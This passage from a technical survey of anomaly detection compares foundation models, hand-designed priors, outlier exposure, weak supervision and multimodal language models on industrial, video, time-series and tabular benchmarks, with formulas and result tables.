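3. DINOv2 computes representations of both versions. If they differ too little, the software discards the pair, because the generator has probably failed to draw a defect.

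AnomalyVFM keeps the encoder's original weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, throughout the network. The trainable parts make up about a tenth of its 346 million parameters. Its average AUROC over nine industrial datasets was 94.1%, compared with 90.8% for the best earlier method. The adapters and the generated images both contributed. Without adapters, the same encoder reached 89.1% when trained on real defects from another benchmark and 92.1% when trained on the generated ones, so the more varied artificial defects were evidently more useful than the real ones.

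The generated images also contain assumptions. Each defect lies on the object, in a rectangle between 5% and 34% of the image's width. Allowing defects in the background too lowered the average AUROC by 1.4 points, so restricting them to the object fits the benchmarks. The filter in the third step helps too, since removing it lowered AUROC by 3.8 points. But the filter discards any realistic defect that hardly changes DINOv2's representation, so the detector gets little training on the defects that its pretrained features are least likely to reveal.

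### Time series and one-line formulas

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the temperature of a machine every minute. Time-series foundation models train on large collections of such sequences, usually by forecasting the next values or by reconstructing values that the model receives. To detect anomalies, the designer compares the model's output $\hat y_t$ with the actual value $y_t$ and uses the squared error as the score:

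$$s_t = \lVert y_t - \hat y_t\rVert^2 .$$

This works only if anomalies are harder to predict or reconstruct than normal values. Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026), in *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners*, tested the assumption with five popular families of models: MOMENT, Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and TSPulse. They varied the models' size and the length of the context window, which is the stretch of the series that a model receives. They compared the results with two baselines that need no training, the squared difference and the moving-window variance. In their usual form these are

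$$(x_t - x_{t-1})^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1w\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t}(x_i-\bar x)^2,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the last $w$ values.

None of the five families differed significantly from these baselines. A statistical test can miss a small advantage, so this result does not prove that the methods are equally good. But if detection depended on forecasting skill, a model with hundreds of millions of parameters should have a large advantage over a subtraction.

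The baselines are also forecasting and reconstruction errors, but from very simple models. The squared difference is the squared error of a forecast that the next value will equal the last one. The variance is the average squared error of replacing every value in the window with the window's mean. So the finding implies that pretraining improved the predictions without making anomalies stand out more. Suppose a small model's errors are typically 4 units on normal values and 8 on anomalies. If a larger model reduces these to 1 and 2, it forecasts much better, but the ranking of normal and anomalous values can stay the same.

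Zhu and colleagues conclude that anomalies are not consistently harder for these models to forecast or reconstruct. For example, if a machine's temperature jumps from 20 to 35 degrees and stays there, the squared difference between consecutive readings is 225 at the jump and 0 afterwards. A good forecaster also adapts once its context window contains several readings of 35, so its error may fall while the machine is still overheating.

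Reiss and colleagues excluded reconstruction methods from their theorem, but the failure here resembles the one they describe. A model that can represent more kinds of patterns can also represent more kinds of anomalies. *Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models* calls this overgeneralization and finds it often in series with strong slow-moving components.

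### Were the tests too easy?

The term "one-liner" comes from an older dispute about time-series benchmarks. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh had argued that many of these benchmarks were so flawed that they gave an illusion of progress. Some anomalies were so trivial that one line of code could find them. Some series contained implausibly many anomalies, and some labels were wrong. In other series the anomaly tended to come at the end, because the recording stopped when the machine broke, so a detector could do well just by flagging the last few values.

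A tie between the foundation models and one-liners on trivial anomalies would be weak evidence about how good the models are. To avoid trivial anomalies, Wu and Keogh assembled a new archive in which each series has a single measurement and a single anomaly, often one that they inserted. Later benchmarks contain many more datasets, which were checked by hand. They also use measures such as VUS-ROC, a version of the AUROC that tolerates alarms slightly before or after the labelled interval.

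The newer tests haven't clearly favoured foundation models either. *MOMENT* (2024) reports results on 248 series from Wu and Keogh's archive. Nearest neighbours had a mean VUS-ROC of 70.6%, compared with 67.0% for MOMENT without further training and 68.4% after training its last layer. These scores are far from perfect, so the anomalies were not trivial for any of the methods. However, MOMENT did better on adjusted F1, which credits a detector with a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any part of it. MOMENT scored 0.585 without further training and 0.628 with it, compared with 0.554 for nearest neighbours. *Time Series Foundational Models* (2024) found that statistical and specialised deep-learning models consistently did better than foundation models.

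Foundation models have done better in some other studies. Park and Yoon (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Adaptation Strategies for Time Series Foundation Models*, found that they beat detectors trained for the task. In *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Oil and Gas Drilling*, Chronos-2 had the highest F1 on both drilling problems tested, although the size of its advantage depended on the problem. These studies used different baselines from Zhu and colleagues, and beating a specialised network is weak evidence for foundation models if that network wouldn't beat a detector written in one line of code.

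### Making time-series models less general

If a model reproduces anomalies too well, one remedy is to restrict what it can reproduce. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Normality Constraint Learning*, do this without changing the model's weights. They take a few normal stretches of the series in question and find the directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ in which the model's representations of them are most concentrated. For each direction, a small added network moves a new representation $z$ towards a normal position:

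$$\tilde z = z + \beta_i\,(\alpha_i - v_i^\top z)\,v_i .$$

Here $v_i^\top z$ is the current position along the direction, $\alpha_i$ is the learned target and $\beta_i$ controls how far to move toward it. With $\beta_i = 1$, the new position is $\alpha_i$. The model then produces its output partly from the corrected representations. This output looks more normal than the anomaly, so the error grows.

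Zhou and colleagues report that this consistently improves detection across several families of models. But the choice of directions is another prior. The formula changes the representation only in those directions, so an anomaly that shows up mainly in other directions may get little correction, and the model can still reproduce it.

*THEMIS* (2025) looks for anomalies in the model's internal representations instead of its forecasting errors, assuming that normal stretches form tight clusters there. This is the same method used for images, and it carries the same risk that irrelevant attributes hide the relevant one. A third group of models trains directly on artificial anomalies. Zhou and colleagues warn that if these anomalies are unrealistic, the models may specialise in deviations that never occur in practice.

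### Tables and simulated anomalies

Models can learn less from pretraining on tables, because a column might contain blood pressure in one table and account balances in another, and neither helps a model interpret the other. *FoMo-0D* (2024) nevertheless proposes a foundation model that detects outliers in a new table without training on it. Models of this type learn from simulated tables. A program generates normal and anomalous rows, and the network receives a set of rows $D$ and a new row $x$ and learns to predict whether $x$ is an anomaly.

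What such a network learns follows from the way it trains. If the training penalises it by $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the correct label, the best possible output is the true probability within the simulation. With a share $\pi$ of anomalies, that is

$$q^*(x,D)=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{sim}}(x\mid \text{anomaly},D)}{\pi\,p_{\text{sim}}(x\mid \text{anomaly},D)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{sim}}(x\mid \text{normal},D)} .$$

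This rises with the ratio of the two densities, so the network ranks rows by the likelihood ratio of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The numerator is the density of anomalies, which normal data don't provide. It comes from the simulator, so whoever writes the simulator chooses the prior over types of anomaly. A larger network, or more simulated tables, brings the output closer to $q^*$ but doesn't make the simulated anomalies more realistic.

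In the earlier example with bell-shaped normal values, a network trained only on widely spread anomalies would fail on those that cluster tightly around the average, just as density scoring did. If the simulator produces both kinds equally often, a perfectly trained network has an AUROC of about 91% on the spread-out kind and 93% on the clustered kind. Broad simulation therefore protects against the types of anomaly the designer can think of, with little loss in detection performance, but not against a type that nobody simulated.

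To avoid simulation, one can write each row as text, including the column names, and flag as anomalies the rows to which a language model gives a low probability. The column names may help the model judge which combinations of values are odd, such as a pregnant patient aged nine. But this is still density scoring, so a row with an unusual but harmless street name could also get a high anomaly score.

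### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between factory inspection and time series probably comes from how anomalies are scored. SuperADD compares a new image with stored examples of normal products, so an encoder that represents defects more clearly directly improves detection. The time-series models that Zhu and colleagues tested relied on prediction error, which pretraining can reduce for anomalies as well as for normal values. If methods based on internal representations improve steadily with larger time-series models, the score was the main problem; otherwise, the pretrained representations may lack the relevant information.

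Photographs also have more structure in common with each other than time series or tables do. Edges, textures and surfaces occur in almost every picture, so an encoder that never trained on factory images can still represent a crack in a metal nut. A rise of ten units means different things on different sensors, and a number in a table can't be interpreted without knowing which column it belongs to.

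Finally, most production lines count visible damage to an object as an anomaly, which is why one set of generated defects could work on nine industrial datasets. A designer who simulates anomalies for time series or tables can assume much less about what an anomaly looks like, because a spike in electricity use might come from a fault in one building and a public holiday in another. Even in factories the shared prior has gaps, and on MVTec AD 2 the detectors still have trouble with missing parts and barely visible scratches on cans.

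## What does a task-specific prior look like, and what does it cost?

Designers seldom know exactly what the next anomaly will look like, but many know roughly where to look. They can build this knowledge into what the detector measures, or supply it through labels and example anomalies. Either way, the detector gets better at finding some anomalies and usually worse at finding others.

### Three representations designed by hand

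Hoshen describes three detectors that combine a standard density score with a representation designed for the task. One inspects products such as cookies, potatoes and cable glands using 3D scans that record both shape and colour. Horwitz and Hoshen (2022) built it in *Back to the Feature*, assuming that a defect is local, can affect colour or shape, and remains a defect from any viewing angle.

Their detector, BTF, describes the shape around each point with a method from 2009. It finds the point's nearest neighbours on the surface and builds a histogram of how the surface's direction varies among them. Rotating the object doesn't change these differences, so the histogram stays the same. BTF joins the histogram to PatchCore's colour features for the same spot and scores the combined features by nearest neighbours.

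Colour alone gave an AUROC of 78.5%, shape alone 75.3%, and the two together 86.5%. Using both helps because a hole in a cookie can look like a chocolate chip from above, while discoloured foam can keep its normal shape. Two neural networks designed for 3D data did far worse, at 58.7% and 52.4%. Horwitz and Hoshen attribute the success of the older shape method mainly to its rotation invariance. However, this invariance means that an undamaged component mounted the wrong way round could get a normal score.

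Security footage requires different measurements. In *Attribute-based Representations for Accurate and Interpretable Video Anomaly Detection*, Reiss and Hoshen (2022) assumed that an unusual event involves an unusual speed, posture or type of object. Their system first finds every object in a frame. For speed, it estimates how the object's pixels move between frames, sorts the movements into eight directions and averages the speed in each. For posture, it locates 17 points on a person's body and adjusts them to remove the effects of the person's size and position in the frame. For type, it uses CLIP's representation of the object.

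The system computes a separate density score for each description, rescales the three scores to a common range, and adds them. The eight numbers for speed therefore count about as much as the hundreds from CLIP. If the system had used a single distance over all the numbers, irrelevant variation in CLIP's representation could have hidden an unusual speed. The table gives the frame-level AUROC on two collections of outdoor footage.

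| Descriptions used | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| Posture | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| CLIP | 85.4% | 72.5% |
| Speed and posture | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| All three | 93.3% | 85.1% |

On ShanghaiTech, where many anomalies are running people and fast vehicles, eight numbers describing speed did much better than CLIP, and adding CLIP to speed and posture lowered the score slightly. Reiss and Hoshen suggest that irrelevant attributes often dominate CLIP's representation. On Avenue, where the anomalies include unfamiliar objects, CLIP added 5.5 points. The loss on ShanghaiTech also depends on the measure, since adding CLIP raises the average per-video AUROC from 88.8% to 89.6%. So a rich representation with its own separate score did little harm even where it wasn't needed, much like the earlier detector that divided its false alarms between beaks and everything else.

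The system keeps no record of where an object is, so someone walking calmly into a forbidden area would probably go unnoticed.

### Sets of parts

Hoshen's remaining example concerns images in which every part is normal but the combination is wrong. In the MVTec LOCO dataset, a correct bag of hardware contains two screws, two nuts and two washers. A bag with three nuts and one washer is faulty, although each nut looks fine. PatchCore, which scores an image by its most unusual patch, has an AUROC of only 55.3% on these bags.

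Cohen, Tzachor and Hoshen (2023), in *Set Features for Anomaly Detection*, assumed that what matters is which parts an image contains, regardless of their arrangement. Their method, SINBAD, works as follows:

1. A pretrained network computes a representation $f$ for each patch of the image.
2. SINBAD draws a random direction $r$ and calculates $r^\top f$ for every patch, which reduces each patch to one number.
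3. It sorts these numbers into a few bins and counts the patches in each, which gives a histogram.
4. It repeats this for many directions and joins the histograms into one long list. It then compares the list with those of normal images, using nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance.

An earlier version of the paper, *Set Features for Fine-grained Anomaly Detection* (2023), specifies five bins for each of 1,000 directions, which gives 5,000 numbers for each set of patches.

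The directions are random because nobody knows in advance which one will separate a faulty bag from a good one, and many random directions are unlikely to all fail. Suppose one image has patches at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and another has patches at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Both average $(0.5, 0.5)$, and both have one 0 and one 1 on each axis, so averages and histograms along the axes can't distinguish them. Projecting onto the direction $(1,1)$ does, giving 0 and 2 for the first image and 1 and 1 for the second.

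A simplified version of SINBAD detected these faulty combinations with an AUROC of 79.7% when it averaged the patches, 82.2% when it used histograms along the original axes, and 86.1% when it used histograms along random directions. The full method reached 91.2% over five products, compared with 69.0% for PatchCore. On the bags of hardware, the full method reached 81.1%.

SINBAD does less well when position matters. On boxes of pushpins it scored 88.9%, while a method that reconstructs the whole image scored 97.5%. It is also weak on the dataset's local defects, such as scratches and dents, where it scored 85.5% against 93.8% for EfficientAD, a detector designed for such damage. Averaging the two detectors' anomaly scores gave 92.7% on faulty combinations and 95.8% on local defects, better than either detector alone on both. Complementary priors can therefore work better together, and Cohen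 and colleagues recommend combining methods when the type of anomaly is unknown.

### Declaring what doesn't matter

Training can build in a prior too. In contrastive learning, a designer alters each training image, for example by cropping or blurring it, and trains a network $f$ to give the original and the altered version similar representations. If this succeeds perfectly for some alteration $T$, then

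$$f(T(x)) = f(x)$$

for every image $x$, and any score computed from $f$ is the same for both versions. The detector no longer raises false alarms over harmless changes of this kind. It also can't detect an anomaly that differs from a normal image only by $T$. A network trained to ignore rotation, for instance, may fail when the orientation of a part is what matters.

This kind of prior needs no labels, so it is inexpensive, but it is easy to overlook. Anyone who downloads a pretrained network also adopts its makers' choice of alterations.

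A designer can instead label the normal examples by the attribute that matters and train the network to tell its values apart. In tests by Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, labelling the right attribute improved detection, while labelling the wrong one sometimes made it worse. The method assumes that anomalies will have a new value of the labelled attribute, and few designers know enough to choose that attribute with confidence.

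It is often easier to name an attribute that doesn't matter. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) gives the example of a system that looks for traffic violations. If every taxi driver in the normal footage is a woman and every bus driver a man, an ordinary detector may flag a woman driving a bus even though she has committed no violation. The operator can't list every possible violation but knows that the driver's gender is irrelevant.

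Red PANDA requires a label for the irrelevant attribute on each normal image. Let $n_i$ be that label for image $x_i$, and let $\operatorname{sim}$ measure the similarity of two representations. The main part of the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \log \sum_{i,j:\,n_i=n_j} e^{\operatorname{sim}(f(x_i),\,f(x_j))} ,$$

which pushes apart the representations of images that share a label. Each group of images then spreads out evenly over the same space, so an image's position reveals little about its group. A second network has to rebuild each image from its representation and its label. This discourages the first network from discarding other information. Red PANDA then scores new images by nearest neighbours.

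To test the method, Cohen and colleagues left some harmless combinations out of the training data. In a collection of shoe pictures, for example, the training data included photographs of boots and sketches of sandals, but no sketches of boots or photographs of sandals. Slippers were the true anomalies. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC for DN2, which has no guidance, and then for Red PANDA. The ideal value in the last column is 50%, because a good detector would treat new harmless combinations like familiar images.

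| Dataset and irrelevant attribute | Anomalies against all normal images | Anomalies against new harmless combinations | New harmless combinations against familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D, camera angle | 94.6% → 98.5% | 91.6% → 98.0% | 56.4% → 50.6% |
| SmallNORB (toys), camera azimuth | 90.8% → 95.3% | 76.8% → 94.3% | 81.9% → 58.1% |
| Edges2Shoes, photograph or sketch | 50.0% → 78.1% | 45.5% → 71.9% | 63.1% → 71.1% |

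On the shoes, DN2 more often than not rated a harmless combination as more anomalous than a slipper. Red PANDA largely corrected this, but it gave harmless combinations higher scores than familiar images more often than DN2 did, so the removal was evidently incomplete.

The labels can take very little work to obtain. CLIP distinguished photographs from sketches with 99.97% accuracy, and factory staff already know which camera took each picture. The stricter requirement is that the relevant attributes have similar distributions in every group. If one camera films only cars and another only trucks, making the two groups look alike also removes the difference between cars and trucks. The method had also worked only on synthetic or carefully curated images. A detector that ignores camera angle will not report that a camera has come loose.

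Removing one irrelevant attribute does little to improve sensitivity in general. In the model behind the no-free-lunch theorem, detection depends on $\Delta^2/\sqrt d$, so doubling that ratio requires removing three quarters of the attributes. Red PANDA is most useful when a known irrelevant attribute will vary in new ways after deployment and would otherwise cause many false alarms.

### Training on other people's anomalies

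Images that are certainly not normal are easy to find, since the internet is full of them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used such images to train a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the classifier gives probability $f_k(x)$ to class $k$ out of $K$. Outlier exposure trains it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\Big] .$$

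The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the reference data $D_{\text{in}}$. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability for an outlier $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With ten classes, the second term is 2.3 when the probabilities are equal and 6.1 when one class gets 99% and the others share the remaining 1% equally. At test time, the detector flags inputs whose highest class probability is low.

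For a classifier of CIFAR-10 pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing any that also appeared in CIFAR. Training with these outliers raised the average AUROC on several kinds of unfamiliar image from 89.3% to 97.8%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the false positive rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The same technique raised the AUROC on house numbers from 15.8% to 75.8% for a generative model that, like Glow, had given them a higher density than CIFAR-10 pictures.

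The outliers serve as a sample from a guessed anomaly distribution, the half of the likelihood ratio that normal data can't provide. The guess can be rough. Training a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers made it better at detecting emojis. But the outliers must be varied. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection hardly improved when they used only the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Normal images with added noise didn't work either, because the network memorised the noise pattern. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly reduced detection of easy ones such as pure noise.

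Li and colleagues found a more serious drawback. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure. The second network was better at detecting most kinds of new object, though not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. But its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered pictures of the ten familiar classes, and also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The loss on ordinary pictures may be avoidable, since Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ so that accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The loss on altered pictures is harder to avoid, because a network trained to give low confidence on anything unfamiliar will tend to do the same for a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. Using a separate network for detection would protect the classifier, but that network might flag the altered pictures.

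Another option is to add an "unseen" class to the classifier and train it on outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to detect hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. Results from Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a broader selection of outliers than these two classes would have worked better. Even so, the extra class protects only against anomalies similar to the outliers it was trained on, and in applications such as driving, each anomaly may differ from the previous ones.

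### What a few labelled anomalies buy

Real anomalies from the task itself are better evidence than borrowed ones. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by comparing 36 methods on 61 datasets. Their metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores the share of anomalies in the data.

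The percentages in the next table are the share of training anomalies that have labels. DevNet is designed for a handful of labelled anomalies, and CatBoost is a general-purpose classifier built from decision trees. The no-labels column gives the median of the unsupervised detectors.

| Data and method | No labels | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, DevNet | 0.365 | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.722 |
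| Tables, CatBoost | 0.365 | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.883 |
| Images, DevNet | 0.360 | 0.459 | 0.694 | 0.798 |
| Text, DevNet | 0.093 | 0.272 | 0.512 | 0.705 |

On tabular data, DevNet gained more from the first 1% of anomaly labels than from the other 99%. But the choice of method matters when labels are this scarce. XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, scored only 0.241 on tabular data with 1% of the labels, well below the median detector that used no labels.

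Specialised methods lose their advantage once a few anomalies are labelled. With five labelled anomalies per table, LimiX, a foundation model for tables, scored 0.641, compared with 0.578 for PReNet, one of the best specialised methods. LimiX receives the labelled anomalies marked 1 and all other rows marked 0, and predicts the labels of new rows without further training.

Yao and colleagues also tested the methods on new types of anomaly. They trained them on anomalies far from the normal data, then tested them on a mixture of these and subtler types. DevNet and similar methods did best when all the test anomalies were of known types, but their scores fell sharply as the share of new types grew. In one example, with images of metal nuts, DevNet gave high scores to the known defects and almost zero to the new ones. LimiX detected both. GANomaly, which learns mainly to reconstruct normal data,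 also detected both, but with many false alarms.

Labelled anomalies are a strong prior, but only over a narrow range of anomalies, and some methods treat them as a complete list. Labelling normal examples as anomalies generally did more damage than leaving real anomalies unlabelled, so annotators are probably better off leaving doubtful examples unlabelled.

### Learning from unlabelled data

A detector in use receives a stream of inputs, some of which are anomalies, although nobody has labelled them. If a share $\pi$ are anomalies, the stream has the distribution

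$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\pi)\,p(x\mid\text{normal}) + \pi\,p(x\mid\text{anomaly}) .$$

*Constraining Anomaly Detection with Anomaly-Free Regions* (Toller, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) starts from this mixture and adds the knowledge that anomalies never occur in a given region. An engineer might know, for example, that a machine never fails within a certain temperature range. Suppose 72% of inputs fall in that region, and the normal distribution puts 80% of its probability there. Then $0.8\,(1-\pi) = 0.72$, so 10% of the inputs are anomalies. More generally, any estimate of the normal distribution and of $\pi$ has to agree with the share of inputs in the region.

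The algorithm starts with a region assumed to contain no anomalies. It randomly labels some inputs outside that region as anomalies, fits a distribution of normal data to the rest, and corrects any conflict between the fit and the count. It then averages the scores over several random labelings. It outperformed the best existing method on a dataset with a known anomaly-free region. The designer still has to assume the distribution's general shape, such as a bell curve, and the algorithm will treat any anomalies inside the region as normal.

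A designer who also has a clean sample of normal data can do without both assumptions. Dividing the mixture by the normal density gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p(x\mid\text{normal})} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\mathrm{LR}(x) ,$$

where $\mathrm{LR}(x)$ is the likelihood ratio of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The left side rises whenever $\mathrm{LR}(x)$ does, so both rank inputs in the same order, whatever the value of $\pi$, as long as it isn't zero. Blanchard, Lee and Scott used this in 2010 to reduce anomaly detection to ordinary classification between two samples. One trains a classifier to tell the clean sample from the unlabelled one and uses its output as the anomaly score. The designer can set the false positive rate on clean examples held back from training, without knowing $\pi$.

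The information about anomalies now comes from data. In the earlier example with bell-shaped normal values, density scoring failed when the anomalies clustered around the average. This classifier would flag values near the average because they are more common in the unlabelled sample than they would be if all the data were normal.

The method needs enough anomalies in the unlabelled sample. In the earlier example of 100 equally common kinds of bird photograph, all the anomalies are in one unknown kind. Among 10,000 unlabelled photographs with 1% anomalies, each kind contains about 99 normal photographs, give or take 10. The anomalous kind contains 100 more, so it stands out clearly. A detector that flags it and four others catches every anomaly at a false positive rate of 5%. Without the unlabelled sample, a detector with the same false positive rate would catch 5% of anomalies on average.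 With only 0.1% anomalies, the anomalous kind has about 110 photographs instead of 100, and more than a dozen other kinds will reach that number by chance. Making the excess as clear as before would take a million photographs, so anomalies that are ten times rarer require a sample a hundred times larger.

A richer representation also gives the classifier more chance differences between the samples to learn, so it needs more examples. This problem shrinks as unlabelled data accumulate, but more normal data does not reduce the loss of sensitivity in the theorem of Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen.

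The normal inputs in both samples must also have the same distribution. If the clean photographs come from an old camera and the unlabelled ones from a new camera, the classifier will learn to recognise the new camera. The same ambiguity limits detectors that adjust their thresholds after deployment.

Finally, future anomalies must resemble those already in the stream. This assumption is reasonable for a recurring type of fraud or a worn tool that keeps making the same scratch. But the unlabelled sample contains no examples of a new kind of fault, so training does not teach the classifier to give it a high score.

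## Can a general model supply the missing prior itself?

So far the prior has come from people, who chose what to measure, labelled examples or listed likely defects. A large model might do much of this work for them. People have written a lot on the web about cracked bottles, burglaries and reckless driving, so a model trained on it may encode which deviations people care about. In that case, scaling would improve the prior as well as the representation. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real datasets share structure, and the same may be true of the anomalies people want to detect.

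The theorem of Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen doesn't rule this out. It covers a fixed score, whereas a model that accepts instructions can change its score from one request to the next.

### Comparing images with words

CLIP's shared space for pictures and captions lets a detector compare a picture with a description of damage. WinCLIP, a 2023 detector that Ren and colleagues treat as representative of this approach, uses captions along the lines of "a flawless bottle" and "a damaged bottle". Let $z$ be the representation of the image, and let $t_n$ and $t_a$ be those of the normal and anomalous captions. In its simplest form, the score is

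$$s(x)=\frac{e^{100\cos(z,t_a)}}{e^{100\cos(z,t_n)}+e^{100\cos(z,t_a)}} ,$$

where the cosine measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. A photograph with a similarity of 0.24 to the damaged caption and 0.22 to the flawless one scores 88%. The designer supplies the product's name but no pictures of it.

WinCLIP averages over hundreds of handwritten captions and also scores small windows of the image, because defects can be tiny. AnomalyCLIP instead learns one description of normal objects and one of damaged objects, neither of which mentions a product. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) lists AUROCs on MVTec AD of 91.8% for WinCLIP and 90.9% for AnomalyCLIP. On VisA, the other inspection benchmark, WinCLIP scores 78.0% and AnomalyCLIP 82.1%.

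For factory damage, a general idea of "damaged" seems nearly enough. Yun and colleagues added their caption-based directions to WinCLIP and tried two sets of captions. General words such as "malformed" gave 92.6% on MVTec AD and 80.0% on VisA. Captions naming each product's defects, such as "bottle with large breakage", gave 92.5% and 80.6%.

Captions can also fail badly, especially when they describe only what is normal. Yun and colleagues tested one such method, MCM, on celebrity photographs in which glasses were the anomaly. Its AUROC was 5.7%, which means that given one photograph with glasses and one without, it almost always rated the one without as more anomalous. This is possibly because a caption such as "a person without glasses" still mentions glasses, and so matches pictures that contain them. A method that also used captions for possible anomalies reached 82.6%.

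The second method needs a list of candidates. If sparrows and finches are normal, the designer might add "squirrel", "bat" and "parrot", and the score is the share of the total match that goes to the added labels:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{candidates}} e^{100\cos(z,t_c)}}{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{normal}\,\cup\,\text{candidates}} e^{100\cos(z,t_c)}} .$$

Envisioning Outlier Exposure (EOE), a method from 2024, uses a language model to propose classes that look similar to the normal ones before the detector has received any anomalies. These proposed classes take the place of the real outliers used in outlier exposure, so the guess about how anomalies are distributed comes from the language model instead of the designer.

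The guess need not be exact, but bad candidates can worsen detection. In a test by Yun and colleagues, coloured digits from 0 to 4 were normal, digits from 5 to 9 were anomalous, and the candidate captions included irrelevant numbers such as 13. Comparing images directly with the captions gave an AUROC of 91.2%, slightly below the 92.4% from unguided nearest neighbours. Using the same captions only to choose which directions of the image representation to keep gave 98.5%, and this method still reached 96.2% when the captions named only the normal digits. A rough list therefore seems safer for choosing attributes than for defining anomalies.

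### Multimodal models as inspectors

Multimodal language models accept images along with written instructions, so a user can show the model a normal product and ask whether another has a defect. *MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this, with 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images from MVTec AD, VisA, MVTec LOCO and GoodsAD, a collection of supermarket goods. One of its seven tasks is to decide whether the product is defective. The others include naming the defect, locating it and identifying the product. Each question comes with one normal image for comparison.

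*Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for newer models. Guessing would score 50% in the first column and about 29% in the second.

| Model or group | Deciding whether there is a defect | Average of the seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 95.2% | 86.7% |
| Other people | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 83.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with EVAD | 78.9% | 81.4% |
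| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 73.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 68.6% | 74.9% |

The human scores are rough because they come from eight people and 177 examples. The average also overstates the models' detection ability. GPT-5.5 identified the product correctly 95.2% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the experts, but was far worse than the experts at judging whether it was defective.

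GPT-5.5 was hardly better than GPT-4o at detecting defects, while Gemini-2.5-Pro was 13 points ahead of it, so general ability doesn't predict this skill well. The comparison leaves out models released late in 2026, which may do better. Size helped within one older family, InternVL2, where detection rose from 60.0% with 8 billion parameters to 68.3% with 76 billion. Specialised training can make up for small size. *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model, trained on inspection data, that beat much larger general models on MMAD.

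The results for the four image collections are more informative than the average. Qwen3-VL-8B was correct on 86.9% of MVTec AD and 82.4% of VisA, but on only 62.7% of MVTec LOCO and 60.3% of GoodsAD. Scratches and cracks are defects in almost any product, but a bag of hardware in MVTec LOCO may be faulty because it contains three nuts and one washer. A model can't determine from general knowledge how many washers a particular manufacturer puts in a bag. The normal image shows the right number, but the model must still infer that the number matters and the arrangement doesn't.

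A missing prior explains only part of the errors, though. Chen and colleagues' method, EVAD, leaves the model's weights unchanged and makes it inspect the image more closely. The model first names up to three parts worth checking. A search then zooms in on these parts or widens the view around them, and the model rates the evidence for and against a defect in each region. It then reconsiders its first answer using the three most useful regions. This raised accuracy on GoodsAD from 60.3% to 74.1% and on MVTec LOCO from 62.7% to 69.5%, although accuracy on VisA fell by 1.6 points. Since the same model did better after a closer look, it had evidently missed some defects that it could recognise.

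General models also raise many false alarms. Yao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MMR-AD*, gave several of them a normal image and a test image and asked for the location of any defect. On VisA, GPT-5 flagged 94.5% of defective products, but only 63.3% of its alarms were correct. These figures and its overall accuracy of 65.8% imply that it also flagged roughly 70% of normal products. PatchCore, fitted to all the normal images of each product, was 83.0% accurate, although its threshold was chosen to give the best result. GPT-5 located defects with only 18.5% accuracy, even under a very lenient standard for overlap, and *AD-Copilot* (2026) reports a similar weakness in other general models. When a general model correctly calls a product defective, it may therefore sometimes be basing its answer on something other than the defect.

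The false alarms suggest that these models' default criteria for a defect are too broad. Yao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on inspection images, then gave it a list of the defects that could occur in each product and told it to ignore other minor differences. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 79.0% on VisA and from 88.8% to 91.0% on MVTec AD. The list was unusually good because it came from the dataset's own labels. Without a reference image of a normal product, accuracy on VisA was only 62.5%. The list and the image both provide information about the task, and the model still benefited from them after extensive training on other products.

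MMAD also supplies some of this information, because the model can learn what to look for from a multiple-choice question that lists four possible defects. *RobustMAD* (2026) objects that this format doesn't resemble open-ended inspection.

### The same runner on a track and on a highway

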